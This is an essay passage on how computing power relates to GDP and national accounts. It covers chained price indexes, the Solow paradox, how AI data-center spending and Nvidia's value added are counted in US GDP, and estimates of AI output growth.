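A country's share of computing power can be measured by where the chips are, who owns them or who uses them, and the results differ. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. The 10% figure from the import data is based on where chips ended up.

Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that US rules don't limit how much computing a Chinese customer may rent remotely, even on Nvidia's newest chips, and that nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much is rented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives an estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents, which includes an allowance for such rentals.

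The owners and users of computing capacity can also differ within the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, and much of Google's capacity goes to outside customers instead of its own AI laboratory. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data center owned by Elon Musk's competing AI company.

None of these measures is quite the same as government control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) lists the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine, while operations on Swiss soil account for one. In Vietnam, local companies hold one and operations there account for four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

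### Income and computing

Richer countries have much more computing capacity. The World Bank reports that in June 2025 high-income countries had 97% of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers. This share overstates the difference, because China has largely stopped submitting its machines to the list. For similar reasons, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds.

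According to the World Bank, the United States has 200 times as many secure internet servers per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as a low-income one. US output per person is roughly 14 times that of middle-income countries and more than 100 times that of low-income ones. Servers per person therefore rise roughly with the square of output per person, so a country twice as rich has about four times as many.

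A country whose income doubles won't necessarily get four times the computing, because rich countries also tend to have reliable electricity, banks that lend for twenty years, courts that enforce contracts and many engineers, all of which both raise income and attract data centers. Computing also raises income by making companies more productive, which accounts for some of the relationship. Even among rich economies, the relationship is loose, as the EU's share of AI computing shows.

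If the whole relationship were causal and applied to AI chips, a poor country whose output per person grew by 6% a year would have 3.2 times as much computing per person after ten years. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and at that rate it grows 3.2-fold in about 15 months.

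## Why real GDP barely registers a vast rise in computing

Computing capacity can grow many times as fast as real GDP. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending when they calculate real GDP, and computing's share has so far been small.

### Turning spending into quantities

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) mostly has data on spending, not quantities sold. It calculates the quantity of most products by dividing spending by a price index (BEA, *Estimating Methods*, 2023). If Americans spend $14 million on a product whose price has risen 12% since the reference year, they have bought $12.5 million worth at reference-year prices.

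Any error in the price index therefore causes an opposite error in the quantity. Statisticians traditionally build such an index by tracking the price of the same product from one period to the next. That works for cement, but computer makers frequently replace their models. If a company replaces a $1,000 machine with one that is twice as fast at the same price, statisticians have no matching model to compare, and the index may miss the improvement.

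Hedonic adjustment gets round this by estimating how much buyers pay for each characteristic. Statisticians collect the prices and specifications of many machines from two years and fit an equation such as

ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + c × ln(memory) + d

where b and c show how much more buyers pay for speed and memory, and d, which applies only to machines from the later year, is the change in price for an unchanged specification. Suppose b is 0.5. A machine that is twice as fast then counts as 1.41 times as much computer (2^0.5), and if it costs the same as the old one, the index records a 29% fall in price.

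Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, report that BEA's quality-adjusted price index for computers fell by an average of 11% to 19% a year between 1970 and 1993, depending on the subperiod. Without the quality adjustment, the recorded fall would have been much smaller.

But a hedonic index measures extra speed by its value to buyers, not in FLOP. In the example, doubling the speed therefore adds only 41% to the official quantity. Part of a rise in computing can thus disappear from the statistics before statisticians combine computers with the rest of the economy.

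### Adding up different products

Computers and haircuts have no natural unit in common, so statisticians value both at some set of prices. They can compare output in years 0 and 1 at the earlier year's prices, which gives a Laspeyres index, or at the later year's prices, which gives a Paasche index:

L = Σ p₀q₁ / Σ p₀q₀

P = Σ p₁q₁ / Σ p₁q₀

where p and q are the price and quantity of each product. In a small example with apples and oranges, BEA finds that output grows by 20% at the earlier prices and 6% at the later ones.

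Since 1996 BEA has used the Fisher index, √(L × P), which gives 12.7% for the fruit example. BEA calculates a Fisher index for each pair of neighboring years and multiplies the results to make a chained index. The growth figure for 2014 to 2015 therefore uses only the prices from those two years.

A simpler formula comes very close to the same answer:

g(Y) ≈ Σ sᵢ × g(qᵢ)

where g is logarithmic growth, Y is now real GDP, and sᵢ is product i's share of current spending, averaged over the two years. If a product accounts for 1% of spending, a 10% rise in its quantity adds about 0.1% to real GDP.

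Before 1996 BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. Computer prices had fallen so far that measured growth could depend heavily on which year was chosen. Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated that this method would put US growth in 1998 at 4.5% with 1995 prices, 6.5% with 1990 prices, 18.8% with 1980 prices and 37.4% with 1970 prices.

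The 37.4% figure is calculated correctly, but it values 1998's computers at prices that would have stopped almost anyone from buying them. As Whelan points out, computer output would never have risen so much if prices hadn't fallen.

### Two goods over twenty years

In a hypothetical economy, people spend $1 on computing and $99 on everything else. Each year for 20 years, the quantity of computing doubles and its price halves, while nothing else changes. Spending on computing stays at $1, so nominal GDP stays at $100, but the quantity of computing rises by a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

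| Prices used | Calculation | Real output after 20 years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| First year's | (99 + 1,048,576) / 100 | 10,487 |
| Chained (Fisher index, linked every year) | √(1.01 × 1.00503) = 1.0075 a year, for 20 years | 1.16 |
| Last year's | 100 / 99.000001 | 1.01 |

(Linking the index more often than once a year brings the chained figure down to 1.15, which is 2^(0.01 × 20).)

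Computing makes up 99.99% of final-year output at first-year prices, even though people spend 1% of their money on it. At final-year prices, the first year's computing was worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent, so the increase to a dollar's worth adds 1% to output. The chained index values each year's increase at roughly the prices people were paying at the time.

In the identity C = Y × s × e, nominal GDP (Y) and the compute share (s) are unchanged, so the whole million-fold increase in computing comes from price-performance (e). Real GDP rises by only 15% or 16%, which doesn't reflect the size of that increase.

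The result depends on computing's share of spending staying at 1%, which requires the price elasticity of demand, η, to be exactly 1. The next table keeps the million-fold fall in price and the $99 of other output but varies η, which measures how strongly buyers respond to the lower price. It assumes continuous linking.

| η | Rise in the quantity of computing | Computing's final share of spending | Chained real output after 20 years |
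|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16,000-fold | 0.02% | 1.02 |
| 1 | 1 million-fold | 1% | 1.15 |
| 1.3 | 67 million-fold | 39% | 8.3 |

With an η of 0.7, computing could grow forever and never add more than about 2.4% to real output, because people spend less and less on it. If η is 1.3 instead, computing becomes a large part of the economy and its growth shows up clearly in real GDP. So even a vast rise in computing shows up in GDP only to the extent that people keep spending money on it.

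### Wentworth's argument and the replies

In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth notes that US real GDP had risen only about sixfold since 1960, even though an ordinary laptop or smartphone would have cost at least a hundred times the average person's annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made one at all. He attributes the small rise to the use of recent prices, at which computing power costs next to nothing and so has hardly any weight in real GDP.

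Wentworth gives the example of an economy that makes three units of apples and three of brass, each at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people buy 15 units. Output triples at the old prices but rises by only 36% at the new ones. He concludes that real GDP growth mostly tracks the production of goods that nobody has revolutionized. On this view, a smooth GDP curve is not evidence that technology advances smoothly. Real GDP could look smooth even after a huge jump in AI, because the calculation would be dominated by things that were still hard to produce, such as, he suggests, paintings by the old masters.

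Readers objected that the BEA and the statistical agencies of most other rich countries use chained indexes, which they adopted partly to deal with this problem. Wentworth had mentioned chaining but thought it did not much change the lesson for long periods.

The objection has some force. A Fisher index for the apples and brass shows output doubling, well above the 36% increase. In the economy where computing stays at 1% of spending, the revolution in computing adds about 0.7 percentage points to growth every year, enough to raise a 2% growth rate to about 2.7%. Wentworth's conclusion fits best when people devote a smaller share of their spending to the good that has become cheap. Brass falls from half of all spending to a third, so a further improvement in brass-making would add less to growth than the last one did.

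Other readers thought that cheap goods deserve their small weight, because each extra unit is worth less than the one before. In 1960 computers did work such as planning space flights, while many of today's transistors help people watch short videos. A good can also become vastly cheaper without mattering to anyone. For example, wine made in 2058 can't be bought today at any price, and it will become an ordinary purchase in 2058 without transforming the economy.

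One reply made the point with some mathematics. Over a short period, growth in real GDP matches how much better off consumers are, because prices show what one more unit of each good is worth to them. Over a long period the match is exact only for certain preferences. One such case is Cobb-Douglas preferences, under which people always spend the same fraction of their income on each good. For the two-good economy these are

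U = x^0.01 × z^0.99

where U is utility, x is the quantity of computing and z the quantity of everything else. A million-fold rise in x multiplies U by 1.15, which is what people would gain from having 15% more of everything. If they really have these preferences, the chained index is right and the million-fold rise was worth about 15% to them.

It is hard to tell from prices how much computers are worth to their users. A market price reflects only the value of the last unit sold, and the first few computers were worth far more to their users than the latest ones are. A product that is cheap from the start is especially hard to value. One reader imagined a pill that added 30 healthy years to a person's life. The pill would add a lot to measured growth if it started out expensive and slowly got cheaper, but very little if it cost almost nothing from the first day. In the second case, GDP might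 even fall as people stopped needing so much medical care.

Wentworth later agreed that GDP at 1960 prices would be no better as a measure of well-being. His claim was about what the GDP curve shows about technology, and for questions about compute it still holds despite the objections. Growth of 0.7% could come from a doubling of computing or from a 0.7% rise in the output of everything, and the GDP figure alone doesn't show which.

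### Trammell on prosperity and growth

In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), Philip Trammell, a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that the problem is more fundamental than measurement. He starts from the conditions under which chained real consumption measures prosperity perfectly. Everyone must have the same preferences, and these must be homothetic, meaning that at given prices someone with twice the budget buys twice as much of everything. More real consumption is then always better, and the total doesn't depend on the order in which different goods become plentiful.

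As people get richer, they change how they divide their spending among goods. A billionaire, for example, spends a much smaller fraction of income on basic food than a poor person does. Trammell gives the example of an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Someone then invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People benefit less and less from additional food, so they spend a growing share of their income on music. Eventually almost all spending goes to quartets, and real GDP growth falls from 5% to 1%, even though everyone has as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well.

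If the quartets then disappeared, real GDP would fall further. The economy would again produce only food, and as much of it as if nobody had invented quartets, but its real GDP would be lower. Two economies with identical output today can therefore have different real GDP relative to the same starting point.

Trammell accepts that richer countries are generally more prosperous and that prosperity and GDP have risen together over the centuries, but he thinks the two are only weakly connected across different possible futures. Suppose a fixed number of researchers divide their time equally among n goods, and productivity in each grows by 5/n percent a year. A society that invents more goods is then better off but reports slower growth.

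His most extreme example somewhat resembles the history of computing. Every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, but by then people have moved their spending to newer goods that are still scarce. He compares this with books. Anyone can now make as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but hardly anyone spends money on it because they buy new books instead. In his model, the output of one good after another goes to infinity while real GDP grows at a constant rate.

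These examples prove that growth and prosperity can diverge, but not how often or how far. Trammell says that a precise answer would need an agreed set of probabilities for future technologies, which he doesn't try to provide. He argues more convincingly that the problem has no general fix. Going back to base-year prices would not help, because if someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output measured at the old price of juice would soar without making people much richer. He recommends choosing a measure to suit the question, such as energy consumption for how fast people are using up natural resources. For questions about computing power, the obvious measure is computing power itself, in FLOP or H100-equivalents.

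### The Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth had slowed by about one and a half percentage points in the early 1970s and hadn't recovered, even though companies were spending billions of dollars on computers.

Seven years later, Oliner and Sichel argued that no one should have expected computers to add much. They used growth accounting, which divides growth in output among the inputs that produced it. The contribution of computers is

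contribution = share of income earned by computers × growth rate of the stock of computers

Companies mostly own their computers, so nobody observes the income those computers produce. Oliner and Sichel estimated it as the rent an owner would have to charge. From 1970 to 1992, that rent was about 37 cents a year for each dollar of computers. Of this, 12 cents was an ordinary return on the investment, and 24 cents covered the fall in the computers' value as better ones came out.

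Even at that high rent, computers accounted for only 0.6% of business income, because they made up only about 2% of the value of equipment and buildings in 1993. The quality-adjusted stock of computers grew by 27.6% a year in logarithmic terms. Multiplying this growth rate by the income share gives a contribution of about 0.16 percentage points a year, out of total output growth of 2.77%. Over the 22 years, the stock rose more than 400-fold and added less than 4% to output.

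The method assumes that computers earn the same net return as other investments. Some research on individual companies had found much higher returns, around 81% a year before depreciation. Oliner and Sichel tried that figure for 1987 to 1991, and the contribution to growth rose only to 0.35 points a year. Including software and the workers who run the computers would roughly double the hardware's contribution. But much of the income from computers went toward replacing them, and subtracting that cost leaves a contribution of just 0.06 points a year.

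After growth picked up, Oliner and Sichel used the same method in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000) and found a much larger role for computers.

| Contribution to annual output growth (percentage points) | 1991–1995 | 1996–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | About 0.25 | About 0.6 |
| All information technology (hardware, software and communication equipment) | About 0.5 | About 1.1 |

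The stock of hardware was growing about twice as fast as in the early 1990s, and its share of income had risen from 1.4% to about 1.65%. Computer and chip makers were also becoming more efficient. Oliner and Sichel estimate that the use of information technology and the production of computers together caused about two-thirds of the rise in productivity growth from about 1.6% to nearly 2.7% a year.

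Other economists got quite different estimates of hardware's contribution to growth in the same years, though all were far below the growth of computing itself. Jorgenson and Stiroh's estimate was 0.36 points, partly because they used a broader definition of output and assumed that new computers take a year to become productive. Whelan's was more than 0.8 points. Kiley found a negative contribution because he assumed that installing new computers severely disrupts a company's work, but Oliner and Sichel thought this exaggerated the disruption.

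Sales of new computers also count as output, separately from what the computers help to produce. Whelan calculated that real computer output grew by 60% a year from 1996 to 1998 and that this added 0.6 percentage points to GDP growth of 3.8%.

Growth accounting gives a similar result for AI chips. Korinek and McKelvey estimate US spending on AI compute as rent, which is the measure the method needs. With those figures, AI computing would have contributed about 0.25 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 0.6 in 2025. Capacity grew equally fast in both years, so the contribution more than doubled only because the compute share did. Over the two years, an almost tenfold rise in capacity would have added about 0.8% to output. These figures assume that every chip produced something worth its rent, which is doubtful for chips that were training models nobody had paid for yet.

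### Growth without more computing

Real GDP can also rise a great deal while the amount of computing stays the same. Suppose that in the two-good economy, output of everything except computing grows by 3% a year for 20 years, while the quantity of computing stays fixed and people still spend 1% of their income on it. Chained real output rises by about 80%. Spending on computing also rises by 80% after inflation, but the whole increase goes to higher prices for the same amount of computing.

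This economy has grown much faster than the one whose real output rose 15%, but it has no more computing power than it started with, while the slower one has a million times more. Someone who knew only the two growth rates and assumed that computing power follows GDP would guess wrong about which economy had gained more computing power.

The US economy grew faster in the 1970s than in the following decade, but computing was not the reason. In Oliner and Sichel's figures, output growth fell from 3.42% a year in 1970–1979 to 2.27% in 1980–1992, while growth in the stock of computers barely changed, from 27.8% a year to 27.4%. Computers contributed only 0.09 percentage points of the 3.42% in the 1970s. The rest came from other kinds of capital, more hours of work and rising productivity.

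## Where AI spending and AI output appear in the national accounts

AI adds to measured GDP when companies build data centers, and again when final customers buy the services those data centers provide. Both additions are smaller than the total amounts spent, because statisticians subtract imported equipment and don't separately count computing that one company sells to another as an input.

### A dollar spent on a data center

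GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. When a company builds a US data center, its spending adds to investment. That spending includes any foreign goods the company bought, so statisticians subtract those as imports.

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, put the cost of one rack of 72 Nvidia chips, including its share of the site, at $4.5 million. The rack accounts for 67 cents of each dollar, the building, electrical systems, cooling and other items for 30 cents, and land for 3 cents. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, assumes that the United States imports about 90% of the computers for its data centers and 10% of the construction. At those rates, each dollar of this spending enters GDP as follows.

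| | Added to investment | Subtracted as imports | Left in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 67 cents | 60 cents | 7 cents |
| Building, power, cooling and other items | 30 cents | 3 cents | 27 cents |
| Land (which nobody produced) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 97 cents | 63 cents | 34 cents |

Furman's overall import share is higher, at 75%, because his figures include more equipment for each dollar of construction. That would leave only 25 cents of each dollar. The data center gets all of its chips whichever import share is used. A country that imported every server could multiply its computing capacity while its measured output hardly changed, at least until it sold what the servers produced.

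Estimates of how much technology investment contributed to US growth in 2025 are much higher when they ignore imports. Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year (Fortune, 2025). He added that the economy would probably still have grown without the AI boom, since interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. When Carpinelli and colleagues subtract technology imports, the contribution of technology investment to growth in the first quarter falls from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The adjusted contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third, and it made up about a fifth of all growth over the nine months.

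### When the data center sells its computing

*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak 2025), a BEA working paper, gives the example of a software company that pays $25 to use an AI programming tool for three months. The company uses the tool to write a program, which it sells for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which the AI company produced $25 and the software company $75. The $25 is not counted again because the price of the program already includes it. If the tool also made the software company's programmers more productive, the gain would appear in that company's profits, and the accounts would not connect it to AI.

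Sales to final users count directly toward GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues classify a consumer's ChatGPT subscription as consumption, a foreign company's use of a US data center as an export, and the computing that OpenAI rents to train a new model as investment, because the accounts treat research and development as investment. An hour of computing on the same chip can therefore add to GDP or not, depending on who pays for it and why. If a company offers a chatbot for free, there is no sale to count.

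Carpinelli and colleagues expect these sales to become important quickly. At October 2025 list prices, renting a rack for a year cost $6.6 million to $10.1 million, compared with $4.5 million to install one. They conclude that a year's revenue from new data centers could add about as much to GDP as building them did. This estimate is probably too high, because large customers pay less than list prices and the calculation assumes that most of the computing goes to final users, which no available data can confirm.

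Official statistics have no category for AI, so they can't show how much it contributes to GDP. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), in *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP*, note that BEA's most detailed tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade, but AI chips and AI software share their categories with other products. Anyone who estimates AI's contribution has to decide how much of each broader category to include.

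### The value that Nvidia adds

GDP calculations subtract the full price of an imported server as if foreigners had done all the work that went into it, but much of that price is Nvidia's profit on chips it designed in the United States. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) traces how that profit is left out of GDP.

In Epoch AI's simplified example, Nvidia pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip. It sells the chip for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which builds it into a server and charges a US data center $50,000. Nvidia adds $30,000 of value and the foreign companies add $20,000.

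| | What the accounts should show | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| US investment | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The export is missing because US figures for goods exports come from customs records, and the chip is already abroad when Nvidia sells it. The $30,000 doesn't appear as an export of intellectual property either, because TSMC doesn't pay Nvidia for its designs. BEA has a category for goods that Americans buy and resell abroad, but it covers only goods resold in the same condition, and Nvidia's contractors package the bare silicon before Nvidia sells it. BEA told Epoch AI that it has no source of data on such sales.

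Most American companies that manufacture abroad don't cause this problem. Apple, for instance, adds its markup to an iPhone after the phone arrives in the United States, so the import price excludes the markup.

The gap is the same wherever the server ends up. If a German company bought it, the US accounts would show no investment and no import, and the $30,000 would still be missing. Taiwan correctly leaves Nvidia's markup out of its own GDP, so the markup is missing from gross world product too.

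Nobody can observe the missing sales directly, so Epoch AI estimates them using the operating income that Nvidia books in the United States. By that measure, the missing amount grew by roughly $90 billion over the year before August 2026, and official figures understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points. The estimate could be too high if Nvidia imports some chips at cost, or too low because operating income leaves out what Nvidia spends in the United States on coordinating production.

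GDP figures understate growth only while Nvidia's profits rise as a share of the economy. If that share leveled off, measured GDP would still be too low, but its growth rate would be about right. Epoch AI calculates that if Nvidia's income keeps growing exponentially, the figures could understate growth by almost two percentage points a year by the end of 2028.

Gross domestic income offers a partial check. It adds up wages, profits and taxes instead of purchases, and in principle it equals GDP. It includes Nvidia's profits, so if the two measures had no other errors, domestic income would be larger. In the first quarter of 2026 it was 0.9% smaller. Epoch AI points to larger errors in the income data, such as income that Americans don't report to the tax authorities. The comparison is too noisy to confirm or rule out the missing 0.3 points, so the case depends on Epoch AI's tracing of the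 transactions, which is convincing.

International guidelines issued in 2025 would count Nvidia's foreign sales as US exports, but BEA took five years to adopt the previous set. The correction would not change how many chips the country has or how much compute it can afford. In the identity C = Y × s × e, GDP (Y) would be slightly larger and the compute share (s) slightly smaller, leaving C unchanged.

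### Estimates of the boom's effect on GDP

Furman's November 2026 estimate instead measures how much larger the economy is because of the boom. He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, to compare the actual economy with one in which spending on data centers and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, that spending was 1.3% of GDP above trend, but imports accounted for about 1 percentage point of the excess.

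Over a little more than two years, the AI buildout alone raised the level of real GDP by about 0.3%, adding only slightly more than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. The rise in AI-related share prices, which made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brought the total increase in GDP over that period to about 0.6%.

The model accounts for the extra demand raising interest rates, which holds back home building and other investment. Furman leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. He also warns in *What If?*, which describes the simulations, that FRB/US tends to respond only slightly to any change.

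Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) likewise puts AI's net contribution to measured US growth at about 0.1 percentage points. But in September 2025 the bank's economists estimated that AI had added $160 billion to US output since 2022, or about 0.3 points a year, and that official GDP included only $45 billion of it, according to Fortune (2025). They started from companies' revenues and removed price increases, imported inputs and foreign sales of equipment made abroad.

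Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) reports a similar gap in Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2027. The bank expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points to growth if semiconductors are included and 0.2 if they aren't, because the investment statistics undercount semiconductors. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* suggests that official figures may also miss some investment by the five companies building most of the data centers, and estimates that including all of it would raise measured GDP by about 0.4%.

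| Estimate | What it counts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Furman, buildout only | Extra demand from above-trend spending, after imports and higher interest rates | GDP 0.3% higher by the third quarter of 2026 |
| Furman, with share prices | The same, plus spending by richer shareholders | GDP 0.6% higher |
| Goldman Sachs, September 2026 | AI's net contribution to official GDP | About 0.1 points of growth |
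| Goldman Sachs, forecast for 2027 | AI investment without semiconductors, and with them | 0.2 and 0.6 points of growth |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's added value that official GDP omits | 0.3 points of growth a year |

The figure in the last row would be on top of official growth, which doesn't include it. It can't safely be added to Goldman Sachs's higher figure, because the two corrections may overlap. US AI computing capacity more than tripled in 2025, which is far faster growth than even the largest number in the table.

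### Korinek and McKelvey's measure of AI output

The worked example for 2023 to 2025 uses Korinek and McKelvey's spending and capacity figures. The main purpose of their study was to estimate how much AI output this computing capacity produced after accounting for improvements in the models.

Korinek and McKelvey derive capacity and spending from data centers' electricity use. For rent, they use the lowest contract price available for each type of chip. They assume an even split between inference and training and adjust each half for quality separately.

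The price index for inference uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Models are grouped by benchmark score, and the index chains together the monthly changes in the lowest price in each group. The price of a token, a fragment of a word, fell by about 97% a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens each year. But answers also became 2.2 times as long each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives about 16 times as much output per dollar, or a 94% fall in price. Spending grew 2.45-fold in 2024, so inference output grew 39-fold.

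The figure for training output relies on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. That makes each unit of computing worth almost three of the previous year's. Computing capacity grew 3.1-fold in 2024, so training output grew 8.8-fold.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute | $36.9 billion | $90.5 billion | $219.2 billion |
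| Capacity (H100-equivalents) | 1.09 million | 3.41 million | 10.7 million |
| Quality-adjusted inference (2023 = 1) | 1 | 39 | 1,500 |
| Quality-adjusted training (2023 = 1) | 1 | 8.8 | 78 |
| Quality-adjusted AI output (2023 = 1) | 1 | 24 | 567 |

The last row comes from averaging the growth rates of inference and training, which gives 2,290% in 2024 and 2,271% in 2025.

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP", which is what the AI sector would produce if it were a separate economy that imported its electricity and labor. It was $251 billion in 2025. Adjusted for quality and expressed in 2023 dollars, it was $31.2 trillion, more than the output of the entire US economy. The adjusted figure is so large because it values AI at 2023 prices, at which buyers would have bought far less of it.

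### Testing the 2,000% figure

Taking a simple average of the two growth rates, 3,798% and 782%, makes growth look faster because the result mostly reflects the larger rate. BEA's usual formula, the Fisher index, gives the geometric mean here because spending on the two halves is equal. Under that formula, output grows by a factor of √(39 × 8.8), or about 18.5, which is growth of roughly 1,750%.

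The even split between inference and training is a guess based on anecdotal reports. With the simple average, growth in 2024 would be about 1,540% if inference took a quarter of the computing and 3,040% if it took three-quarters. Growth would be below 2,000% if inference took less than about two-fifths.

The inference figure also depends on steady profit margins, because it combines AI companies' computing costs with the prices they charge customers. If companies had charged twice their computing costs one year and only one and a half times the next, the lower markup alone would have cut prices by a quarter, without any gain in efficiency. Inference output would then have grown 29-fold instead of 39-fold, and the average would fall to about 1,800%. Korinek and McKelvey cite evidence that margins on inference are positive but modest, which is consistent with steady margins but doesn't establish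 them. They say they can't rule out a decline.

The price index may fall too fast. By the paper's figures, better chips provided only a 1.27-fold gain per dollar in 2024, so the remaining 12.5-fold gain must have come from more efficient models and software, or from thinner margins. Yet its estimate of algorithmic progress in training is less than threefold a year. The two rates needn't match, since a developer can train a small model for longer to make it cheaper to run, but the difference is large.

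The index also follows the cheapest model at each level of performance, but many customers use more expensive ones. The OECD's price index for text models fell by only about half each year. At that rate, inference output would grow about fivefold a year and the average would be roughly 590%. The choice of price index therefore affects the average more than any plausible change in the split.

Even a perfect index of performance might not measure value. Conversable Economist argues that extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to some point and much less after it, so a 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted output need not mean a 2,000% rise in value. A company that uses AI to sort its mail gains little when the model gets better at mathematics.

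Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. They calculate that US real growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed directly into final output. They call this an upper bound, and the estimate is sensitive to the method. Multiplying the logarithmic growth of AI GDP by its average share of the economy, which is roughly what a frequently linked chained index does, gives about 0.8 points for 2024 and 1.9 for 2025.

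The gains probably haven't passed through on anything like that scale. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had only a small effect on overall productivity so far. Most companies use AI lightly or not at all, and the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that mismeasuring AI has much effect on GDP today, but they worry that it could later if AI starts to replace workers instead of only helping them.

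AI output still grew considerably faster than computing capacity in these tests. Even output growth of 590% a year is well above the 213% for computing capacity. The figure of more than 2,000% isn't reliable.

### Which series measures useful computation

Between 2023 and 2025, US spending on AI compute rose 6-fold, capacity 10-fold and quality-adjusted output 567-fold. Of the three, capacity is arguably the best measure of useful computation, although it needs an adjustment for chips that run below their peak speed.

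Spending is a poor measure of computing power because it rises whenever chip rents do. Korinek and McKelvey hold rents constant, so their figures avoid this problem, but actual H100 rents rose 38% in five months without the chips getting any faster. Spending is still the better guide to what AI is worth to its buyers, since it at least reflects what they were willing to pay.

Quality-adjusted output measures what people can do with computation, and most of its growth comes from better models. A forecaster who used it to measure affordable compute and then, like Cotra, adjusted separately for algorithmic progress would count the same improvement twice. It is safer to forecast capacity and multiply it by an explicit estimate of algorithmic progress, so that readers can change each separately.

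Measures of computing capacity include all computation, whether or not anyone benefits from it, so a failed training run counts as much as a successful one. But Korinek and McKelvey's version excludes chips that still lack a building or a power connection, because it is based on the electricity data centers use.

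## The comparison with education

American public schools spend about 2.7 times as much per pupil as in 1970, after inflation, yet 13-year-olds read about as well as they did then. If computing worked the same way, a richer society could spend far more on it and get little more of it. Forecasts that multiply growing GDP by steady price-performance would then be much too high.

### Baumol's cost disease

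In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why some services become more expensive as a country gets richer. Suppose a factory worker makes 10 shirts an hour, a teacher gives one lesson an hour, and both earn the same wage. A lesson then costs as much as 10 shirts. If factory productivity rises by 3% a year, the factory worker makes 20 shirts an hour after about 23 years (ln 2 / ln 1.03 = 23.4). Factory wages rise with productivity, and the school has to match them or lose its teachers. A lesson now costs as much as 20 shirts, though the teacher still gives one lesson an hour.

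*Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019) gives the example of Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14. A performance takes four players 40 minutes, or about 2.7 hours of work, as it did in 1826. At the average wage of an American production worker, those hours cost $3.02 in 1826 and $70.33 in 2010, after adjusting for inflation.

Economists call this cost disease, but Helland and Tabarrok think the name is misleading because nothing has gone wrong. If 10 of every 100 workers teach, the country can keep all 10 in the classroom while the other 90 make twice as many shirts. Education then costs more shirts than before, but it is no less affordable because it still takes 10% of everyone's income.

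The share of income spent on education rises only if people want more lessons as they get richer. To keep the same ratio of lessons to shirts after factory productivity doubles, the country would need about 18 teachers per 100 workers, and education would take 18% of income.

A constant share of a growing income buys no more lessons. If the same were true of compute, productivity growth would raise spending on compute without increasing the amount bought.

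### School spending and test scores

The long record of US school spending comes from the National Center for Education Statistics' *Total and current expenditures per pupil in public elementary and secondary schools* (2021). Later figures from the Center (2025) and from Moore and Nelson's *Revenues and Expenditures for Public Elementary and Secondary Education* (2026) extend it to 2023–24. The table gives all figures in 2023–24 dollars. It covers day-to-day spending and leaves out new buildings and interest.

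| School year | Spending per pupil | Growth per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–20 | $650 | |
| 1949–50 | $2,440 | 4.5% |
| 1970–71 | $6,570 | 4.8% |
| 1990–91 | $11,340 | 2.8% |
| 2009–10 | $15,200 | 1.6% |
| 2023–24 | $17,640 | 1.1% |

After inflation, spending per pupil rose 3.1% in the last of those years. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Public School Spending Per Pupil Reaches Historic High in 2024* (2026) gives a rise of 6.6% for the same year, but about half of that was inflation.

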